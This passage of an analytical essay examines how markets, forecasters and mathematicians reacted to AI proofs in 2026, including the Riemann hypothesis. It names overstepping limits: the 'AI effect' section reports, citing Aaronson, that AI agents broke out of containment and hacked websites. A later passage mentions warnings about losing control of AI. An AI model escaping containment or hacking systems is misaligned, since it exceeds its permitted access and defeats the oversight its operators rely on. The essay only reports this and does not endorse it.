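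Björkegren's own finding has a similar weakness. In some tests, the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields. The difference between open and closed releases is better established than the rise. If the rise is real, it partly offsets the effect of closed releases, so investors need not have changed their beliefs by the implausibly large amount that closed releases alone imply.

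### Whether the releases changed beliefs

Yields fell in both versions of Andrews and Farboodi's paper on whether markets believe in transformative AI. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) introduced the first version with the answer "No", since falling yields suggested lower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. The 2026 version concludes that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. The blog post is about whether investors expect a boom, whereas the paper is about whether AI news affects their view of the whole economy.

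These results are evidence that AI news changes investors' expectations. If investors thought AI would matter only to technology companies, there would be no reason for Treasury yields to move unusually around releases. But yields moved in the opposite direction to what standard theory predicts when investors expect a boom. The view that investors are preparing for explosive growth therefore depends on one of the more complicated explanations, and the data do not strongly favour any of them.

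The results are also compatible with surveys in which most people's views hardly changed, because a small number of funds can move bond prices while the public, and even most economists, expect the same future as before.

Investors may react differently to narrow demonstrations, such as a proof, than to new models, because a bond trader can only try out the models.

### The week of Anthropic's share offering

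The days around the Riemann proof show how little can be learned from one price movement. Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 raised $81 billion, the largest listing on record, according to The Korea Times' *Wall St slides as Anthropic's debut fails to revive AI trade optimism* (2026). Trading began on 19 November. The next day, when the mathematician at Anthropic announced the proof, the company's shares fell 9.1%, Nvidia's fell 13.8% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.3%, as The Straits Times' *Wall St ends sharply lower on AI selloff* reports.

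The ten-year Treasury yield fell by 0.12 points that day, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Plummet To Seven-Month Lows As Anthropic Plunges* (2026). This is close to the average fall that Andrews and Farboodi found around model releases, but the similarity doesn't establish that the bond market was reacting to the proof.

| Date in November 2026 | Ten-year yield | Other news |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 5.14% | Inflation higher than economists had forecast |
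| 19 | 5.05% | Anthropic's first day of trading |
| 20 | 4.93% | Riemann proof; sharp fall in technology shares |
| 25 | 4.85% | Second day of rising bond prices |
| 27 | 4.94% | Rally in US shares |

Yields could have moved for many other reasons. The S&P 500 had fallen for six days in a row before 20 November. Investors were worried about high share prices, the cost of building data centres and the sudden departure of Nvidia's chief executive, and many moved money into government bonds for safety. They also expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December, which would normally push yields up.

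Moves of this size were also common that month. The ten-year yield had risen by nearly 0.30 points in the week before the offering, mostly because of inflation, according to Asianet Newsable's *The Weekly Spread* (2026). RTTNews' *Treasuries Giving Back Ground Amid Rally On Wall Street* (2026) shows that, a week after the proof, the yield had fallen further and then recovered to its level on the day of the announcement.

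Averaging over many dates helps because unrelated news tends to cancel out. Suppose such news typically moves yields by 0.3 points, up or down, in the weeks around a date. A fall of 0.12 points around a single date would then not be noticeable. Over 30 separate dates, however, the average effect of unrelated news would typically be only 0.3 / √30, or about 0.05 points, so an average fall of 0.1 points would be noticeable.

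Even the direction of the move is ambiguous. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around good news about AI progress, but on 20 November investors bought bonds, which lowers yields, largely because they had begun to doubt that AI spending would pay off. The announcement also came on a Friday, so investors who waited for independent confirmation could not trade on the proof until Monday, after a weekend of other news.

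## The AI proofs of 2026 and who changed their minds

Before the AI proofs of 2026, many mathematicians, AI researchers and forecasters had written down what they expected, and many explained afterwards why they had or hadn't changed their minds. This record is clearer than the one for investors, because bond yields show little about what investors made of the Riemann proof.

### Five announcements in six months

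| Date in 2026 | Result | AI system | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Internal OpenAI model | Reportedly only the question; mathematicians later rewrote the proof |
| July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Anthropic's Fable | A friend's suggestion to look at the problem |
| 8 September | Proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down | Internal OpenAI model | The underlying strategy, from earlier research |
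| 6 October | 372 groups of results | Unreleased OpenAI model | A list of about 4,000 problems |
| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Unreleased version of Claude | The starting ideas and much of the direction |

In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed the Jacobian conjecture, which holds that a certain type of function can always be reversed. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later announced the Riemann proof, posted a formula for one that can't be. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* reports that he thanked Fable for "working during the World Cup final".

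The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium problem is to determine whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the fluid moves infinitely fast. OpenAI heard rumours on 1 September that others had solved two Millennium problems, and set its agents to work on all the open ones. The agents solved Navier–Stokes in about 88 hours, according to the company's account, quoted by Willison. The computing cost at least $15 million by one estimate. The proof covers a fluid pushed by a smooth external force, a version the prize allows. The version without a force is still open.

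Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the argument that followed over outside mathematicians' unpublished work. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said that he and Alpöge had solved several closely related problems with AI. According to Quanta Magazine, both teams relied heavily on a strategy from the Madrid mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

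Zvi reports in *AI #189* that the October release included solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, with an average of about three hours of computing per question.

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, holds that infinitely many points called zeros all lie on a single line. Mathematicians took more than fifty years to prove this for 41.6% of the zeros. In August an unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%, according to ČT24's *AI zkusila vyřešit Riemannovu hypotézu*. Its first attempt produced 650 ideas, none of which worked. The second took a day and a half, and the Anthropic employee in charge mostly just encouraged it.

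Alpöge's full proof, released in November, ran to 17 million lines of Lean code. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. On the day Alpöge's proof came out, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof of more than 900 pages that he had worked on for almost twelve years without AI.

### What forecasters had expected

Forecasters had made predictions about several of these problems. In late summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its panel of experts, about AI and the Millennium problems, and *Wave 2* (LEAP, 2025) reports the median forecasts. On Metaculus, isinlor (2020) had asked *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, and Metaculus (2021) has a question about the Navier–Stokes conjecture.

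| Forecasters | Question | Median forecast | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 277 LEAP experts | Will AI solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem? | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | August–September 2025 |
| 12 Metaculus users | When will someone prove the Navier–Stokes conjecture false? | 2081 | October 2025 |
| 21 Metaculus users | When will someone resolve the Riemann hypothesis? | December 2059 | November 2025 |
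| 20 Metaculus users | When will AI, working independently, solve a Millennium problem? | June 2035 | November 2025 |
| 230 Metaculus users | Will AI solve the next Millennium problem to fall? | 38% | November 2025 |

These forecasts look badly wrong, but some of the questions required more than a correct proof. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, recognises the solution. The institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. The process took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only case so far. LEAP also requires that five specialists would agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

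A solution therefore had to appear by the end of 2028 to count by the end of 2030. If recognition takes as long as it did for Poincaré, LEAP's 2030 question will resolve as "no", even though AI helped to solve two Millennium problems in 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave 40% for 2030 but only 2% for 2027 because of the two-year rule.

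The median expert gave a 10% chance for 2027, although that outcome would have required a published solution within about four months of the survey, so many experts had probably overlooked the rule or read the question loosely. Their median of 20% for 2030 was therefore probably mostly a judgement about the mathematics, and as such it was too low. The panel also disagreed widely, with a quarter of the experts giving at least 50% by 2030 and another quarter giving 10% or less.

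Optimists on the panel often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem and might need another year or year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Hassabis was wrong about which company would solve it, but his date was off by only a few months. One expert preferred the opinion of the Clay Institute's president, who thought in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to these problems.

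Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) is stricter still, requiring both independence and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. The Riemann proof probably fails the independence requirement. Alpöge had chosen the approach before Claude overtook him, and the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a news report quoted by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

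The median answer to that question moved later as AI improved. It was December 2033 in January 2025, and December 2035 after the unit distance result. This change is weak evidence of what people believed, because at most twenty people had answered and many users don't revise old entries.

The Riemann question didn't require publication in a journal or a proof by an AI, so its wording can't explain the forecast's error. The Metaculus median was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and at 2035 a week before the proof, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Thirty-five days before the announcement, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, suggested "maybe 2050". Tao had been more accurate about mathematics in general. In late 2025 he said in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that within a few years AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures and that a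 few of those solved might be quite famous.

In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet at even odds that someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026, and he won $200.

Like Thomas Bloom after the unit distance disproof, most of these forecasters learned more about when AI would solve such problems than about whether it could. Anyone who had predicted 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis had good reason to choose earlier dates for other problems too, at least those with checkable answers.

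### Reading the proofs as a warning

Nearly everyone accepts that the feats happened, and hardly anyone drew a conclusion about growth rates from them. The main disagreement is over general capability.

Eliezer Yudkowsky took the Riemann proof as a warning. He pointed out that for three decades people had named such a proof as a sign of dangerously advanced AI, and compared it to a company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Nobody can build a bomb from such uranium, but the same process can enrich it further. He thought the method behind the proof should also work for improving AI.

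Naming the problem in advance answers the worry about selection, but people can also name a bad test in advance. Douglas Hofstadter named chess in 1979, and Deep Blue later won without general intelligence. The uranium analogy also assumes what Yudkowsky needs to show. Engineers know that a plant that can enrich uranium to 15% can enrich it to 90%, but nobody has an equally well-tested theory of how skill at proofs turns into skill at other work.

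His narrower claim about AI research is easier to test. Developers can measure whether a change to a model improves its scores, so AI research has something like a proof checker. But this check is slow and expensive. Lean can verify a proof in hours, while a company may need weeks of computing to find out whether a new training method works.

Two days after the announcement, Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI laboratory, called the proof the greatest intellectual achievement in history in a post. He argued that AI can automate AI research because that research is much less demanding than proving the Riemann hypothesis. Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* quotes him as saying that AI still lacks "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

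Wang ranks tasks by how hard they are for people and assumes that a machine that can do the hardest ones can do all the others. Dreyfuss and Raux measured this kind of human projection in their experiments. Wang also called the atomic bomb a "homework problem" compared with the Riemann hypothesis. That comparison undermines his argument, because physics was a small part of the bomb project and most of the effort went into plumbing and experimentation.

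Wang's own history of AI supports this. OpenAI's o3 began to excel at a contest for talented school students in December 2024, and he considers its hardest problems more demanding than everyday engineering or business tasks. If he is right, AI has been intelligent enough for most office work for two years, so a lack of intelligence can't explain why most firms have not reorganised around it. Economists who expect slow growth could accept Wang's list of remaining obstacles and disagree with him only about how long they will last.

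Elon Musk also thinks superintelligence produced the proof, but he sees limited use for it so far. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that the proof's main effect so far is that theorems that had assumed the hypothesis was true no longer need that assumption.

In December 2025, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave "minimal AGI" a 50% chance by 2028. He defines it as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. In mid-September 2026, a week after the Navier–Stokes announcement, he was still "comfortable" with that number, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. On 25 November, five days after the Riemann proof, he gave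 a provisional 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

Going from 50% to 65% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of just under 2, which is a moderate update. The proof shouldn't be credited with the whole update, because other important evidence about AI progress appeared that month. Most people can't prove famous theorems, so the proof demonstrates an ability from the top of Legg's scale, which he calls full AGI and had expected three to six years after minimal AGI. AI has therefore gained some of the abilities of full AGI before it has all those of minimal AGI, which weakens any forecast that assumes they will arrive in order.

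Martin Bridson, the Clay Institute's president, has probably changed his mind the most. In June 2025 he dismissed AI's prospects with the Millennium problems. In early December 2026 he told the BBC that mathematics was the canary in the coal mine for science and society, and that people should no longer underestimate AI's raw intellectual ability, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*.

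### Reasons for changing nothing

Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician, said that the Jacobian result had not changed his view of what AI can do, because it was "exactly the kind of thing" he would expect. He thought we learned essentially nothing from it except that there are a great many polynomials. The result was a counterexample, which is a single formula, whereas a proof has to explain why something holds in every case. A machine can try far more formulas than a person can.

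It is true that anyone can check a counterexample by calculation, and that someone who finds one may not understand why it exists. But computers had been able to search for formulas for decades, and no one had found a counterexample. If there were too many possibilities to try in order, the model must have been good at choosing where to look, which is a useful skill. Blumberg's distinction also implies that a long proof should count for more. That may have mattered sooner than he expected, because the Riemann proof arrived four months later.

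Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, raised a different objection to the May result in The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*. OpenAI had presented the result as the work of a new and more capable model. Hoel argued that the company needed a control showing that older models would have failed. Without one, the success might have come from searching many problems, from an unusually easy one or from better prompts, rather than from the new model. The mathematician Xiao Ma then got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to reproduce the disproof. Ma told it that a disproof existed, asked for some profound ideas and had it develop one of them.

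That hint helped the model a good deal, though Hoel compares it to the feather in Disney's *Dumbo*, which the elephant believes he needs in order to fly. Most mathematicians believed Erdős had been right, so telling the model that he was wrong removed the main obstacle. OpenAI's agents had no such certainty about Navier–Stokes, but the company started the project only because of rumours that someone had succeeded. Any comparison of AI with earlier mathematicians has to allow for this, because people working on an open problem don't know whether they are wasting their time.

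Even if the hint was worthless, Hoel's objection weakens the May result only as evidence that models were improving quickly. The result becomes stronger evidence that people had underestimated the models they already had. Forecasters who assumed that a public model could do only what someone had already got it to do were starting from too low an estimate of its abilities.

Hoel also asked why models weren't solving many more problems if they were so close to being able to. OpenAI answered that question within five months, with its October release. Hoel hadn't ruled this out, and had described his post as "human copium", a joke about people consoling themselves.

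His more durable argument concerns which kinds of work AI will take over. He distinguishes fields where a computer can check or search for answers from fields such as writing. He observes that language models have produced passable prose for half a decade, but readers still recognise it as poor. This was still true at the time of the Riemann proof. The contents list of Zvi's *AI #196*, published the following week, describes AI as "remarkably bad" at writing. If proving theorems required a general ability that also produced good prose, the same models should have improved at both.

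A columnist in Mint describes a related limit in economics. Unlike prime numbers, people may change their behavior as soon as they read a forecast. If a central bank warns of inflation, for example, firms may raise prices sooner. The columnist is right that more computing power won't make the economy predictable. But human forecasters face the same difficulty, and a machine doesn't need to forecast inflation well to do an accountant's job.

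Other reasons for calm have little to do with doubting AI. The mathematician Eugenia Cheng wrote that using AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis was like flying a helicopter to the top of Everest and calling it mountaineering, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. She grants that the flight would be a great achievement for helicopters, so her complaint is about what mathematics is for, and she could make it while expecting AI to transform the economy.

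Mowshowitz felt "only a small lurch" because earlier results had already convinced him. He was following Yudkowsky's December 2024 advice to imagine hearing that an AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky argued that since this news was going to come, people should react to it immediately. That is sound advice for someone who was nearly certain the proof would come. Someone who gave it a 50% chance of ever happening should have updated only partway in 2024, and the rest of the way if it arrived.

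### The AI effect

People often stop seeing an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. AI researchers call this the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is credited with defining intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet.

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a similar complaint in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), a post written a week after the Navier–Stokes announcement. He describes a "neverending shell game" in which people say the latest alarming AI achievement was to be expected, promise to reconsider when AI does some other thing, and then don't reconsider when it does. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites, and when AI solved major mathematical problems, perhaps even Millennium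 problems. By September 2026 these things had happened.

Aaronson asks whether the recent news, if sent back twenty years, would have looked like the start of an AI takeoff. He is sure that it would. The great merit of this test is that people in 2006 chose their standards without knowing what AI would do next, so they couldn't adjust them to avoid an uncomfortable conclusion.

They also knew less about what the tasks require. If someone had sent news of Deep Blue's victory back to 1958, Newell, Shaw and Simon would have concluded that a machine had reached the core of human intellect, and they would have been wrong. Aaronson's test can't distinguish a real alarm from a mistaken belief about chess. It works better for 2026 than for 1997 because general-purpose language models produced both the proofs and the break-outs, whereas a machine built for one game could never have hacked a website.

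Aaronson adds that nobody now has to trust extrapolations, only the front-page news. He also claims that our lives will mostly revolve around AI, though he admits that AI doesn't yet unload his dishwasher. That claim is still an extrapolation, because the news shows only that the feats happened.

Someone who changes a standard after a success may still be learning something true. Imagine a sceptic who said in 2006 that only a general intelligence could prove the Riemann hypothesis, and who now calls Claude a narrow system that happened to prove it. Suppose the sceptic originally gave equal weight to two views: that a narrow system had a 1% chance of finding a proof by now, and that it had a 25% chance. If the sceptic still believes that Claude is narrow, they should now be about 96% sure of the second view (0.25 / 0.26).

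Sceptics can still believe that AI is narrow, but only if they accept that narrow systems can do much more than they had thought. That should change their forecasts for other hard problems with checkable answers, including some in software and chip design. A sceptic who revises only the verdict on the latest feat, and none of these forecasts, has moved the goalposts rather than learned what the task requires.

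It also helps if the new standard is based on how the machine worked, as with Deep Blue. Blumberg could at least point to the difference between a counterexample and a proof.

Standards that people wrote down beforehand deserve the most trust. In January 2026 Hassabis said that AGI would have to come up with a breakthrough conjecture or a new theory of physics, not just solve an existing conjecture, and that this was five to ten years away. Marcus (2026) recounts this with approval in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. By that standard none of the year's proofs shows that AGI has arrived, and nobody can accuse Hassabis of inventing the standard to explain them away. Yudkowsky, on the other side, deserves equal trust because he named the Riemann hypothesis almost two years in advance.

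The reaction to the Riemann result mostly supports Yudkowsky's prediction that no result short of AGI would work as a fire alarm. People had named this result as a warning sign more often than any other, and when it arrived they disagreed about what it meant. But after Wang warned about losing control of AI, he wrote in a follow-up post, which ETV Bharat reproduces, that the leaders of other laboratories had already said much of the same. A series of such warnings fits Katja Grace's view that concern builds up gradually.

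### Mathematicians and their own careers

The proofs changed some people's expectations a great deal. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

Almost all of them answered before 6 October, so they were reacting to the results up to Navier–Stokes, not to the mass release or the Riemann proof. People worried about AI may have been more likely to respond, which would make the share too high. Students also have other reasons to doubt their prospects in a field with few permanent jobs, but the question was about a change over two months, and the ordinary job market seldom worsens that quickly.

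AI was cheaply doing the work these mathematicians were training for, so they did not have to generalise from the proofs. They could still doubt that it would replace nurses or speed up economic growth. Their answers are good evidence that people react strongly when a demonstration falls within their own occupation. This fits the experiments in which people inferred little about an AI's ability in one subject from its success in another.

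Bettors reacted less carefully. Before the Riemann proof, bettors on one prediction market gave a 5% chance that someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028. This Millennium problem asks, roughly, whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. A week later, they gave it more than a 50% chance. To justify that increase, the Riemann proof would have to be about nineteen times as likely if P versus NP will be resolved before 2028 as if it won't. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, though he thought 5% had been too low.

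### The estimate that moved the forecasters

Professional AGI forecasters made their largest revisions of the year shortly before the Riemann proof, and mathematics was not their main reason. On 5 November METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's staff had spent about eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed employees.

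METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of test scores showed them improving 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. If that is right, Anthropic's models would have improved only about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI.

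Employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model made them up to twelve times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had given them little thought and because speeding up one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR also listed reasons to doubt its main figure. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no important obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident.

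Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence. Anthropic removed much of what METR had found most useful. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement quoted by KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He wrote that publishing the details could give others "a road map" for going faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it was hard to say by how much.

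The result surprised many specialists, including METR's own team, Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself). The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters responded differently to this evidence and to the proofs. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means an AI system so capable that an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The summer update, published after the unit distance and Jacobian results, reported that the project's timelines had become only slightly shorter.

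Its forecasters then changed their minds sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 10 November, reported that all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. Previously, even the author with the earliest date had given only even odds of its arrival before 2029. In the update, they also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. In the same month, the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026).

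The Riemann proof came ten days after the AI Futures revision, so it can't have caused it. The forecasters had good reason to give METR's estimate more weight than a theorem. A proof doesn't show whether the ability behind it extends to AI research, whereas METR tried to measure AI's effect on that research. But the estimate is limited because it covers one company and, like the proofs, concerns tasks that a computer can easily check. The revisions also aren't independent of one another if the forecasters were reading the same report.

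Hassabis had also shortened his estimate before November. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he gave five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 in May, and two to three years in October. The article links his confidence partly to progress with AI agents. Hassabis has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take AI seriously, so his public dates may not exactly match what he believes.

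All these revisions are about what AI will be able to do. No comparable change has appeared in forecasts of growth or employment. The OECD raised some of its growth forecasts two weeks after the Riemann proof, but it gave other reasons, and Wall Street economists expect American growth to slow in 2027. Neither set of forecasts was designed to measure reactions to the proofs. LEAP's last round of answers closed nine days before the unit distance announcement, so it could provide a better measure if it repeats its question about AI's importance in 2027.
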